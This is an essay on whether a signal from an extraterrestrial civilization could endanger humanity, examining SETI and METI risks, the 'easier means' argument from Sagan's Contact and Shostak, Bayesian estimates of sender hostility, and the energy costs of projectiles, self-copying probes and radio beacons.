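# Whether a Signal from a Distant Intelligence Is Dangerous, and What the Reasoning Says about an Unknown AI

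## Signals, senders and the kinds of harm feared

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is the attempt to find signs of technology beyond Earth. Modern SETI began in 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed looking for radio signals between the stars. The astronomer Frank Drake made the first radio search a year later. Astronomers now also look for other signs, such as laser flashes and the waste heat of giant structures around stars. They call any sign of technology beyond Earth a technosignature.

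A search for distant intelligence may find a message, and scientists and novelists have long disagreed about whether a message could by itself endanger humanity. A common argument against the danger is that a sender able to destroy humanity would have easier ways to do it. The strength of this argument depends on who the sender is, what it wants, what it knows about Earth and what a message can do. Much the same questions arise about a highly capable AI on Earth whose aims nobody can observe directly.

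"Sender" here means whoever or whatever produced the signal, which need not be alive. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that traces of a technology could outlast the civilization that made it by geological spans of time. An automatic transmitter might still be running long after its makers had gone.

### Listening and transmitting

SETI only receives signals, which doesn't reveal Earth's presence, so any danger lies in what a signal contains and what people do with it. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI, means deliberately sending signals to whoever may be out there. A transmission tells any recipient, whose intentions are unknown, that Earth is inhabited and where it is, and nobody can call it back. The radio astronomer Martin Ryle opposed sending messages for fear of attack. The geographer Jared Diamond called astronomers who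 were preparing to transmit "naïve, even dangerous".

One answer is that Earth has already revealed itself. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, accept that about a century of radio, television and telephone traffic may have alerted anyone nearby. But this leakage is faint. According to Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, even the strongest signals that Earth leaks in all directions, from mobile-phone networks, are thousands of times weaker than its strongest directed transmissions. Since a signal weakens with the square of the distance, one that is a thousand times stronger can be detected from roughly thirty times as far away. A deliberate beam can therefore reach listeners too distant to detect the leakage.

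Earth can be detected even if humans stay quiet. A distant observer in the plane of Earth's orbit could see the planet cross the face of the Sun, and could perhaps study its atmosphere. Human astronomers find many planets around other stars by looking for such crossings. METI adds to this exposure, but how much it adds depends on how good the other side's instruments are, which nobody knows.

Baum and colleagues recommend keeping messages to simple mathematics at first, because a malicious listener could use details of human biology to design a weapon. They note that earlier transmissions from Earth described the structure of DNA.

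### Beacons and information-bearing signals

SETI researchers often call any signal meant to be found a beacon, as *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) does, to distinguish it from leakage that a search picks up by eavesdropping. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) instead sorts signals by their content, which is more useful for questions of harm. It defines a beacon as a signal whose entire message is that a transmitter exists. An information-bearing signal has content that a receiver can extract, such as pictures, text, plans or a program.

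A plain tone with nothing encoded in it can do no harm through its content, because it gives people nothing to build, run or misread. Garrett calls this kind of signal a "simple carrier" and describes it as "inert". People can still quarrel over a plain tone or answer it, so the science writer Cooper (2026) goes too far in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* by claiming that a detection "cannot possibly hurt us" if people cannot infer its content.

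It may also take years to learn which kind of signal has arrived. The Wow! signal, an unexplained burst that the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977, looked like a plain tone, but Cooper observes that the telescope could register only the energy of a transmission and would have missed any message within it. Garrett describes how a strong, narrow tone could accompany a fainter, broader component that only deeper observation would reveal. Researchers would then recognise first some structure, then a string of symbols, and much later, if at all, a meaning. In a rehearsal called A Sign in Space, a team transmitted a mock alien message and invited the public to decode it. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to decode the picture inside it, a diagram of amino acids.

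Statistical tests cannot quickly show whether a signal carries a message, because well-compressed or encrypted data look almost exactly like noise. Any judgment that a signal is only a "beacon" is therefore provisional, and depends as much on the receiver's equipment and patience as on the signal.

### Distance and delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, and nothing travels faster. If a sender is 600 light-years away, a signal that reaches Earth in 2026 left around 1426. A reply sent at once would arrive around 2626, and anything the sender then dispatched toward Earth could not get here before 3226.

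The delay also limits what the sender can know. When that sender transmitted in 1426, the newest light it had received from Earth had left in about 826. It could have seen a planet with an interesting atmosphere, but no radio, no computers and no sign that either was coming. Earth has leaked radio for about a century, so a signal arriving today can be a response to that leakage only if it comes from within about fifty light-years. A signal from farther away was sent to no one in particular, or to a planet that looked promising.

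The delay would shrink to hours or less, however, if the transmitter were inside the Solar System, on a probe sent long ago. Sheikh and colleagues note that their survey would also detect such a probe.

### What the searches have found

As of early December 2026, nobody has confirmed a signal from another civilization. Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI programme so far, began in 2015 with $100 million for ten years, and Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* confirms that it has not found aliens. Croft, who works on the programme, also reports no technosignatures to date in *The Robots are Coming* (2026). *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) describes a search for radio emission spread over a wide band of frequencies, which most searches ignore. Fifty-one stars in the catalogue matched a radio source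 closely enough to count, but fifty of those sources were known natural emitters and the last was not at the star.

Searches do find candidate signals. Astronomers usually keep a signal if it is very narrow in frequency (natural sources tend to be broad), drifts in frequency as a transmitter on a moving planet would, and appears only when the telescope points at the target. There is so much human interference that some of it passes all of these tests by chance. Starr (2026), in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*, describes a Chinese team whose software made 139,127 detections in data from the FAST radio telescope. After further checks, two of note remained. One was an old case of interference. The other came from the direction of K2-155, a red dwarf 238 light-years away, but ECOticias' *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for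 alien signals* (2026) reports that the clues to its origin point back to Earth.

The most active open cases come from the SETI Institute's survey of the point in the sky opposite the Sun, where a sender would see Earth cross the Sun's face. Gerrard and Sheikh (2026), in *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*, started from nearly 170 million raw detections. By 12 September 2026 they had 25 signals of interest from ten positions, and they plan to observe all of them again. When Shenandoah Country Q102's *Scientists Detect Dozens Of Mysterious Space Signals While Looking For Aliens* (2026) reported the story on 1 December, there was still no proof of contact. Past experience suggests that the signals are interference. But the survey had covered only about 12 per cent of its planned positions, so the lack of confirmed contact so far is weak evidence about whether anyone is transmitting.

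### The idea in fiction and scholarship

The first detailed cases came from fiction, since there was no real message to examine. In *A for Andromeda* (1961), a BBC television series by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, scientists follow instructions in a radio message and build a computer, which designs a living woman as its tool and sets about taking over humanity. Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) touches on the danger of building what a message describes, but never settles what the message means. The characters in Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985) argue over whether the machine described in their message is a weapon, and it turns out to be a means of transport. *Mind Children* (1988), a nonfiction book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes a message that spreads by inducing its receivers to build something that sends it on. Scholarly papers on hazardous signals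 followed from 2004, including work by Richard Carrigan, by Alexey Turchin, and by Michael Hippke and John Learned. In the television series *Pluribus* (2025), the threat is again biological. Astronomers pick up a repeating 78-second signal from Kepler-22, a real planetary system about 600 light-years away, and find that it contains the recipe for an RNA-based virus. Scientists make the virus, it escapes, and it joins all but thirteen people on Earth into a single mind.

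### Four kinds of harm

These stories mostly concern messages whose content harms whoever uses it. Baum and colleagues describe two kinds of harmful content: information that attacks human technology as a computer virus would, and advice that looks harmless but leads people to build a dangerous device. In both cases, someone on Earth has to extract the content and then do something with it, even if that only means running it through a computer.

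A signal can lead to harm by drawing a reply, even if it has no content. A plain tone is enough to make people want to answer, and the answer reveals their presence as surely as any other transmission would. This is the same worry as with METI, except that a known listener now exists. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, reported in June that the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics had updated its declaration of principles, which serves as the field's code of conduct. The revised code rules out a reply without international consultation.

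People could also harm one another. Baum and colleagues expect current disagreements over whether anyone should speak for Earth, and who, to become much fiercer after a detection. Garrett worries that states or companies would race to decode a signal if they believed it held usable knowledge. Some large companies now have the computing power, the AI and in a few cases the receivers to try it alone, and they have no duty to publish. Some scholars fear that one state would try to monopolise contact. Others think a monopoly unlikely, and Garrett expects that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means to record them, would be widely available before anyone understood the content. That would make secrecy harder, but it would not prevent mistakes. An AI system trained only on human languages and images may produce a fluent translation that reflects its training more than the signal, and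 people may act on it.

A signal could also cause harm that its sender never intended, either through its content or through human reactions to it. This harm is a separate category because arguments about an enemy's choices do not apply to it. In one scenario from Baum and colleagues, a well-meaning civilization describes its own biology so that humans can protect themselves from its diseases, and somebody on Earth uses the description to make a disease. In another, the sender is friendly and its knowledge is sound, but the gap between the two societies is so wide that human culture becomes demoralized and collapses. Historical meetings between unequal societies give some support to that fear, although in most of them the stronger society was physically present, and a sender hundreds of light-years away would not be.

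### Threat as capability and intent

Calling a sender a threat means more than saying it could do harm. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer, writing about states in an arms race, expressed perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either estimate is zero, so is the perceived threat, which is why states are not alarmed by a friendly neighbour with a large army or a hostile one with no means of attack.

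We cannot observe either factor in an unknown sender, but we can at least draw an inference about capability. Humans have had radio for about a century, a very short time compared with the age of the galaxy, so Baum and colleagues reason that almost any civilization able to make contact will be older and much stronger. That is plausible, but the signal itself proves only that somebody once had a good transmitter, not that they could cross the distance or that they still exist.

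The sender's intent is even harder to infer from a signal. A sender may be hostile and want to destroy or subdue humanity, indifferent to human interests without wishing harm, or kind. A bare tone is consistent with all of these, and a friendly message with most of them. The Rio Scale, which SETI researchers use to rate the importance of a detection, also leaves out what the sender wants. *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVIII* (Williams, 2026) explains that the scale multiplies the probability that the event is real by a score for its consequences. That score depends on the distance to the source, the prospects for communication and the likelihood that the sender knows of humanity.

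People tend to infer a sender's intentions from its likely capabilities. Baum and colleagues find that the pessimists, including Ryle and Diamond, mostly start from the likelihood that extraterrestrials would be more advanced than us. Cooper recounts that Sagan started from much the same premise but concluded that a species that had survived long enough to spend so much energy on signals must have become peaceful.

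## The argument that a powerful sender would have easier ways to destroy us

Unlike Sagan's belief that old civilizations must be peaceful, the easier-means argument doesn't rely on a guess about the sender's character. It holds that even if the sender wanted humanity dead, a message would be a strange way to bring that about.

### The debate over the Machine in *Contact*

A well-known version of this argument comes from chapter 11 of Sagan's novel *Contact*. Astronomers have received a signal from the direction of the star Vega containing blueprints for a machine of unknown purpose, and delegates from many countries meet in Paris to decide what to do. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a Soviet delegate warns that the Machine could be a Trojan Horse that lets the aliens attack Earth, and urges the others to destroy the data. Devi Sukhavati, an Indian biologist, answers that such an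 advanced civilization wouldn't need to deceive anyone to destroy humanity. Ellie Arroway, the astronomer who is the main character, points to five chairs in the diagrams that would fit human bodies, and concludes that the Machine is a vehicle. Xi Qiaomu, the Chinese delegate, calls the message an invitation that it would be rude to decline, and suggests building the Machine somewhere isolated.

In Black Gate's chapter-by-chapter review, *The Dream of the Numinous*, Sukhavati instead replies that the gap in technology is so vast that humans would be no threat to the Vegans. Turchin's recollection of the scene, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, is close to SuperSummary's account, with the characters deciding that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. Both replies start from the same gap in power and are easy to confuse,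 but the first shows only that the sender lacks one motive for an attack. Only the second is the easier-means argument, because a sender with simpler weapons would have no use for a message even if it had a motive to attack.

In the 1997 film *Contact*, according to its TV Tropes page, the national security adviser Michael Kitz asks Ellie why she thinks the aliens must be benign. She answers that humans pose no threat to them, and that aliens setting out to destroy us would be like humans being hell-bent on wiping out some microbes on an anthill in Africa. Her rival David Drumlin calls this an interesting analogy and asks how guilty people would feel after wiping out those microbes.

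Drumlin shifts the discussion from malice to indifference. Nobody sets out to destroy the microbes on an anthill, but a road crew may flatten the anthill and never think of it again. Ellie's comparison is a reason to expect that a powerful sender wouldn't seek to harm us, but not that it would take care to avoid harming us.

Her point about threat may also be true only for now. Klaes (2010), in *Rethinking Alien Encounter*, suggests that a civilization that plans far ahead might see humans as future competitors for territory and resources, and prefer to remove them before they spread. This objection doesn't refute the easier-means argument, which doesn't assume that the sender lacks a motive.

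### Shostak's version

Outside fiction, Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, states the argument clearly in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018). He was answering a paper in which the astrophysicists Michael Hippke and John Learned warned that telescopes might pick up hazardous messages. Their examples included a computer virus, a threat to blow up the Sun unless humans obeyed, and a trick to make people build self-replicating nanobots that would consume the planet. Shostak accepts that aliens might be unfriendly, but he finds it hard to think of anything humans could do for such aliens that the aliens couldn't do more easily themselves. He compares the blackmail to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they washed our cars. He expects humans to build the nanobots without help within a century or two, so the aliens would only need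 to wait.

This is broader than Sukhavati's reply, because it covers extortion and trickery as well as destruction. But the comparison leaves out distance. People who bullied Neanderthals into washing their cars would be there in person and could wash the cars themselves. A sender hundreds of light-years away can act on Earth only through whoever reads the message. Whether it could "more easily" do the job itself depends on how hard it is to get here.

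Shostak also argues that distant aliens wouldn't know enough about our computers to write a virus for them. A virus has to fit the machine it attacks. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, targeted Windows, and programs written for a Commodore 64 couldn't sabotage a new laptop. Aliens more than 40 light-years away, he writes, won't know that humans have personal computers, and those more than 80 light-years away won't know that humans have computers of any kind.

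Those distances describe what aliens could know in 2018. For a virus targeting personal computers to have reached us by then, its senders would have to be half as far away, within about 20 light-years.

This is a good objection to a virus written for our machines, but it doesn't fit well with the easier-means argument. A sender that doesn't know humans exist can't have compared ways of destroying them, so we can't infer from its choice of a message whether it would want to. Shostak's two points together do count against a targeted attack, because a sender near enough to know about us may have better weapons and a distant one can't tailor its code to our machines. They don't rule out a message written for any recipient, which could include its own instructions for use.

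He adds that SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would turn any message into "digital goo". This averaging protects the search, but it would no longer protect anyone once astronomers had found a signal and pointed better equipment at it.

### The premises, one by one

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The sender is far more capable than humanity.
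2. The sender knows that humanity exists and where it is.
3. The sender has a cheaper or surer way to destroy humanity than a message.
4. A sender bent on destroying humanity would choose that way and would not send a message.

Therefore a message is evidence that its sender is not bent on destroying humanity.

The characters in *Contact* take the sender's superiority for granted. In a passage from the novel reproduced in HighExistence's *If mankind were contacted by an alien race*, human quarrels look absurd beside "a nonhuman civilization of vastly greater capabilities". Superiority is likely in a real case too, but skill with radio doesn't guarantee skill at crossing space. Humans, for example, can send messages to planets they can't reach. In 2009 the Hello from Earth campaign used a NASA-owned telescope in Australia to beam messages at a planet of the star Gliese 581, 20.3 light-years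 away. The messages will arrive around 2029, but any spacecraft humans have built would take many thousands of years to make the trip.

The Vegans in the novel also plainly know that somebody is here, because one layer of their signal is a television broadcast of Adolf Hitler opening the 1936 Olympics, which they recorded and sent back. Vega is only about 26 light-years away, close enough for the broadcast to have reached it and been returned. A real signal might come with no such proof, and a distant sender would have transmitted before any human radio reached it.

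The argument depends mostly on the premise that an easier way exists. Klaes describes how a sender could fit rocket motors to asteroids and steer them into Earth, use a starship as a projectile at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, or set off an exploding star. He points out that humans could be moving small asteroids within a few decades, so any species that had reached the Solar System by starship could certainly do it. This makes the premise very strong for a sender that is already here or can get here, but a sender that can't get here couldn't use the asteroids.

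Waiting may be easier than using any weapon. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, attributes to Sagan the suggestion that malevolent extraterrestrials might look at humanity and decide to wait for it to destroy itself. If that is right, even a sender with no ships has an easier option than sending a message. But waiting is far from certain to work, and an easier option only matters to the argument if it is good enough for the sender to prefer it.

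Turchin's case for the danger rests on senders that have no good alternative to a signal. The attack he describes requires civilizations close enough to send large amounts of data but too far away to travel here easily. He thinks the star KIC 8462852, which once drew attention for its odd dimming, is probably too close for such an attack at 1,600 light-years. Turchin and Shostak therefore disagree less than it seems, because Turchin appears to accept that nearby senders would come in person, and Shostak's remark that a powerful sender would have easier methods is hardest to defend for the remote senders that worry Turchin.

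The premise that a powerful sender would choose an easier weapon over a message seems like common sense. A message works only if the people it is meant to kill cooperate, and it shows them where to look for the sender. Klaes thinks a ship used as a projectile would be very hard to track and virtually impossible to stop, so a sender that had one would probably say nothing beforehand. Still, a sender could use both, or could care about something besides efficiency. It might reject the most efficient weapon if it wanted the planet undamaged or wanted nobody to trace the attack.

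### What the conclusion does and does not cover

Even if all four premises are true, the argument makes only one hypothesis less likely, that a sender with other means of destroying humanity wants to do so. A message could still cause harm in several other ways, which the argument does not make less likely.

A sender that wanted to take over human labour, industry or obedience would have no use for an asteroid, because the impact would wreck what it was after. Klaes imagines alien missionaries who feel a sacred duty to convert everyone else. They would want an audience, so a message would suit them. A sender that wanted to spread copies of itself would also have a use for whoever received the signal.

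The argument doesn't apply to Drumlin's case, an indifferent sender, because such a sender never chooses a way to destroy humanity, so it doesn't matter that it had better ones available. It doesn't apply to accidents either, including those that a kind sender causes. Shostak, who thinks an alien transmission is unlikely to be a Trojan horse, still worries that a gift of knowledge a thousand years ahead of ours could leave scientists without a purpose and take away much of humanity's drive to discover things. In the novel, one of the Russians has a milder, related fear, that humans will be like peasants at a grand party, laughed at and shown who their betters are.

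The argument doesn't apply to an untargeted broadcast, because its sender has no particular victim in mind. The sender may have aimed at thousands of stars, or at none. If it didn't know Earth existed, it makes little sense to ask why it didn't send a projectile instead.

### The argument in numbers

The argument can be put as an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *s* be the chance that a hostile sender signals, and *q* the chance that any other sender does. ("Sender" here includes a civilization that could signal but may stay silent.) Then

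posterior odds of hostility = prior odds × *s*/*q*

The prior odds are the odds before the signal arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it arrives. The fraction *s*/*q* is the likelihood ratio. A signal is reassuring if this ratio is below one and bad news if it is above one.

Suppose the prior probability of hostility is 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) and *q* is 20 per cent. In a thousand equally likely cases in which one civilization could signal Earth, the civilization is hostile in 100 and not hostile in 900. With *q* at 20 per cent, the 900 non-hostile cases produce 180 signals.

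The easier-means argument is strongest if hostile civilizations have better weapons and almost never signal. In that case *s* might be 1 per cent, and the hundred hostile cases would produce only one of the 181 signals. The probability that a hostile sender sent a given signal would be about 0.55 per cent, about an eighteenth of what it was.

Now suppose that the distances are so great that a hostile civilization can reach Earth only with a signal, and *s* is 90 per cent. Then 90 of the 270 signals come from hostile cases, so the probability of hostility rises from 10 per cent to one third.

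| Chance that a hostile sender signals (*s*) | Hostile signals | Other signals | Probability that the sender is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 180 | 0.55% |
| 5% | 5 | 180 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| 90% | 90 | 180 | 33% |

These inputs are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them. The 90 per cent figure also depends on a message being able to do the damage. If it can't, a hostile civilization that can't travel has little reason to send one.

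As the table shows, distance protects us from only some dangers. Gilster (2020), in *Exploring the Contact Paradox*, would prefer the first signal to come from an ancient civilization far away toward the centre of the galaxy, or better still from another galaxy, because extreme distance would make the experience non-threatening. He is right about ships and armies, but a message that is dangerous in itself is just as dangerous from another galaxy. Distance also weakens the easier-means argument, because a more distant sender is less likely to have an easier way of reaching us than sending a message.

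Nobody would know which kind of hostile civilization had sent a signal, so *s* has to be an average. Suppose that 90 of the 100 hostile civilizations have other means and signal 1 per cent of the time, and that the remaining 10 have only signals and use them 90 per cent of the time. Together they produce 9.9 signals, and the probability of hostility after a signal is 5.2 per cent. That is lower than the original 10 per cent, so on these figures a signal is mildly reassuring. It stops being reassuring if more than about a fifth of hostile civilizations have only signals. The argument mostly rules out civilizations that would rarely have signalled anyway, since about nine in ten hostile signals come from those with no easier means.

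Only the ratio of *s* to *q* matters, but people who use the argument usually give reasons why *s* should be small and say little about *q*. If both are 1 per cent, a signal doesn't change the probability that the sender is hostile. If peaceful civilizations are less likely to signal and *q* is only 0.1 per cent, that probability rises to just over half, even though a hostile civilization would hardly ever signal. Human behaviour is a poor guide to the right value. Sagan helped to write the message that the Arecibo telescope transmitted in 1974, and humans have sent others since, but they have listened far more than they have deliberately transmitted.

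The content of the signal matters too. In *Contact* the delegates have instructions for building a machine, which are much more specific evidence than a signal alone, so *s* and *q* should be the chances of sending such instructions. If half of all hostile signals contain something to build, but only one in twenty of the others do, the likelihood ratio becomes ten times larger. The 0.55 per cent then rises to about 5 per cent, and the one third rises to 83 per cent. Ellie's five chairs barely lower these figures, because a sender that wanted to trick humans into building a weapon would have good reason to draw chairs.

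A signal can also be dangerous without being hostile. In the most reassuring case above, there is one hostile signal and 180 others. If one in ten of the others would do serious harm without anyone intending it, the probability that the signal is dangerous is 19 in 181, or about 10.5 per cent. Eighteen of those 19 dangerous signals come from senders to which the easier-means argument doesn't apply.

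If Sagan's argument from long survival is right, hostile civilizations are rare among old ones, and the prior should be lower than 10 per cent. His argument does not affect the estimate of how likely the remaining hostile ones are to signal. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Sagan adds that the fear may be a projection of humanity's guilty conscience about its own past.

### "They would have destroyed us already"

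The easier-means argument often appears with a second claim, that powerful hostile aliens probably don't exist because humanity would be dead by now if they did. Klaes uses this claim to set aside beings with godlike powers, presuming that they would already have got rid of humans if they wanted to. But he admits that such beings may be too wise and kind to do it, may not care, or may intend to do it and not have got round to it. They could also be waiting for humans to destroy themselves, like Sagan's patient extraterrestrials.

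Humans may also have been detectable for too short a time for an attack to have reached us. Earth has been leaking radio signals for about a century. If a civilization noticed them and sent a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, the weapon could have arrived by now only if it came from within about nine light-years, because the radio would take nine years to get there and the weapon about ninety years to come back. Only a handful of star systems are that close, so we can learn almost nothing about the rest of the galaxy from having survived this long.

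A civilization that attacks living planets on sight would have had far longer to attack Earth than one that waits for radio signals. Klaes cites an estimate that a species could colonize the whole galaxy in about 3 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of 10 billion years. Life has existed on Earth for much of the galaxy's history. At first sight, its survival is strong evidence that no civilization within reach routinely sterilizes planets.

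But there is a selection effect here, because only civilizations that have survived can ask whether they have. Suppose a thousand civilizations arise in each of two galaxies. In the peaceful galaxy, all of them live to wonder about aliens, while in the violent one, attackers wipe out nine hundred before they get that far. The hundred survivors in the violent galaxy have the same clean record as everyone in the peaceful one, even though their prospects are much worse.

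Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. On one view, whoever is asking was bound to find themselves alive, so survival favours neither galaxy. On another, called the self-indication assumption, people should give more weight to hypotheses that make observers like them more numerous. The peaceful galaxy has ten times as many civilizations able to ask, so on this view survival favours it by ten to one.

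Some evidence avoids the problem because people could have seen the opposite and lived to report it. A conquered people could still report its conquest, so Klaes has a stronger argument when he observes that Earth seems to be free of alien conquerors and settlers. Survivors could also see the ruins of a neighbouring civilization or the traces of a failed attack on Earth. Nobody has found any, although astronomers have searched too little of the sky for this to count for much.

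Anyone who does treat survival as evidence has to be careful not to use it twice. In the mixed example, 90 hostile civilizations have other means and 10 have only signals. If 81 of the 90 would have struck by now, humanity's survival rules them out. That leaves 19 hostile civilizations beside the 900 others, and the prior probability of hostility drops from 10 per cent to 2.1 per cent. It would be using survival twice to then apply the easier-means argument with *s* at 1 per cent, which would lower the figure to 0.1 per cent.

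That is a mistake, because the value of *s* has changed as well. Our survival rules out most of the hostile civilizations with easy weapons, which hardly ever signalled. More than half of the 19 that remain can attack only by signal. Their average *s* is about 48 per cent, so they send about nine signals between them, and the correct probability of hostility after a signal is 4.8 per cent. The signal more than doubles the probability of hostility, and the careless calculation gives a figure about 45 times too low.

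We can avoid the error by lowering the prior once to account for our survival, then recalculating *s* for the hostile civilizations that could still be out there. The selection effect makes little difference to the final answer. Someone who thinks our survival is not evidence against hostile civilizations keeps all hundred hostile cases and gets 5.2 per cent instead of 4.8, because the ones that survival rules out would hardly ever have sent a message.

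## What it would cost to do harm by ship, by projectile or by signal

The easier-means argument works only if the sender has a cheaper or surer weapon than a message. However, Hippke and Learned (2018) remark in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that a malicious message would cost less than sending battleships, though they give no figures. Shostak was answering this paper, which argues that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

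Sending a signal very likely costs less than sending battleships, but a hostile sender has other choices. It could launch a heavy projectile at great speed, or send a small machine that builds what it needs on arrival. Besides price, these methods differ in how long they take, how many targets they reach and how much the sender has to know.

### Projectiles

A projectile does its damage with the energy of its motion, and the sender has to supply all of that energy at launch. Near the speed of light, *c*, the energy of a mass *m* moving at speed *v* is

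(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At 90 per cent of light speed, γ is about 2.29, so one kilogram carries 1.29 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules. That is roughly 28 megatons of TNT, about half the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

According to Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013), a 1,000-kilogram craft would strike with energy equivalent to 0.1 gigatons of TNT at a tenth of light speed, 3.3 gigatons at half light speed and 131 gigatons at 0.99*c*. He puts the world's entire nuclear stockpile at 6.5 gigatons.

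Destroying a civilization takes more than this. Common estimates put the energy of the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs at around 100 million megatons. To match it, a sender would need to accelerate a projectile of about 3,600 tonnes to 0.9*c*. That would take 4.2 × 10²³ joules, or some 700 years of humanity's present energy use. A civilization that collects the light of its star could easily supply this, since the Sun gives off that much energy in about a thousandth of a second.

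If half of the launcher's energy reaches the projectile, accelerating one kilogram to 0.9*c* takes about 65 terawatt-hours of electricity. At five US cents a kilowatt-hour, each shot would use $3.2 billion of electricity, not counting the cost of building the launcher.

A projectile would be hard to aim. From 200 light-years away, Earth is about 1.4 millionths of an arcsecond across, and it moves by its own width every seven minutes. A projectile at 0.9*c* would fly for 222 years and have to arrive within minutes of the right time, so it would need to steer itself near the end. It would also have to survive hitting dust on the way. At 0.99*c*, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade blast.

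The attacker would also have old information. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, so even a weapon travelling at almost light speed would arrive about 400 years after the light used to aim it had left the target. With 100,000 civilizations, the lag would be almost 900 years. By then the target civilization may have settled other parts of its planetary system, in which case a strike on one planet would leave survivors. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, 5,000 survivors would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen's paper gives a little over 700, which is too short).

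### Ships that stop

A ship that stops has to carry the means of braking, which makes up most of its mass at high speed. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what this takes for self-copying probes, which land on an asteroid or planet, use its materials to build more probes, and send those onward. Fixed machines such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic coils, launch the probes, so each probe needs fuel only to slow down.

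The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass the probe needs at launch. The ratio of starting mass to final mass grows exponentially with the speed the rocket has to shed, and more slowly if the exhaust is faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a payload of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. With a fusion rocket, braking that payload from 0.8*c* requires a probe of about 14 tonnes, and braking it from 0.99*c* requires one of more than a billion tonnes.

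They therefore pair each kind of rocket with a speed it can brake from: 0.5*c* for nuclear fission, 0.8*c* for fusion and 0.99*c* for antimatter. They also consider a probe with no braking rocket, launched at 0.99*c* toward galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would slow it on the way.

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that a civilization could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors from the material. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send fusion probes to every galaxy they could reach, about 760 million. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy.

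Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. They estimate that about 31 probes must set out at 0.99*c* for one to reach the most distant galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous grains would raise it to about 700 trillion.

A patient attacker could avoid most of these problems by travelling slowly. By the same equation, a probe with the 500-tonne payload and a fission rocket that only has to brake from 0.1*c* would weigh about 6,300 tonnes and need 2.8 × 10²¹ joules at launch. That is less than a hundredth of the energy of the dinosaur-scale projectile, and the probe wouldn't need to carry destructive energy, because it could steer asteroids that are already here. But it would take 2,000 years to cover 200 light-years.

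### Signals

A radio signal doesn't need to brake, and its beam is easy to aim. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (Benford, Benford and Benford, 2008) describes a transmitter whose beam is 50 arcseconds wide. At 200 light-years, the beam would cover a region about 3,000 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, so the sender wouldn't need to know which planet had listeners, or whether any did.

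One broadcast reaches every listener in its path because each antenna catches only a minute part of the beam. Additional listeners therefore add nothing to the sender's cost, whereas each additional target for a projectile requires another projectile. Benford and colleagues also find that the cost of a well-designed beacon grows in proportion to its range. Within the disk of the galaxy, the number of stars in range grows roughly as the square of the distance, so a sender who spends twice as much reaches about four times as many stars.

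Even humans could afford a beacon. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, put the cost of reaching 1,000 light-years at $6.8 billion for a continuous beacon and $1.2 billion for a pulsed one. The largest example from Benford and colleagues would cost $13.1 billion and reach about 19,000 light-years, if the listener had an antenna as large as the transmitter's. It would radiate 218 gigawatts during its pulses. Transmitting 1% of the time, it would use about 7 × 10¹⁶ joules a year, so the energy of one dinosaur-scale projectile would run it for six million years.

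| Means | Energy, before launcher or transmitter losses | Time to cover 200 light-years | What it reaches | What the sender must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile, 1 kg at 0.9*c* | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 222 years | One city | Where Earth will be, to within its own width |
| Projectile, 3,600 tonnes at 0.9*c* | 4.2 × 10²³ J | 222 years | One planet | The same |
| Self-copying probe, 500-tonne payload at 0.1*c* | 2.8 × 10²¹ J | 2,000 years | One planetary system, then others | Which stars have material to build with |
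| Pulsed beacon, sweeping | 7 × 10¹⁶ J a year | 200 years | Every star its beam passes over, out to about 19,000 light-years | Nothing about any one listener |

On these figures, Hippke and Learned look right by a wide margin. But the beacon in the table only reveals that its sender exists, and a sender that wants to do harm through a message's content has to transmit that content. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (George, Chen and Varshney, 2021) shows that a signal needs much less power to be detectable than to communicate.

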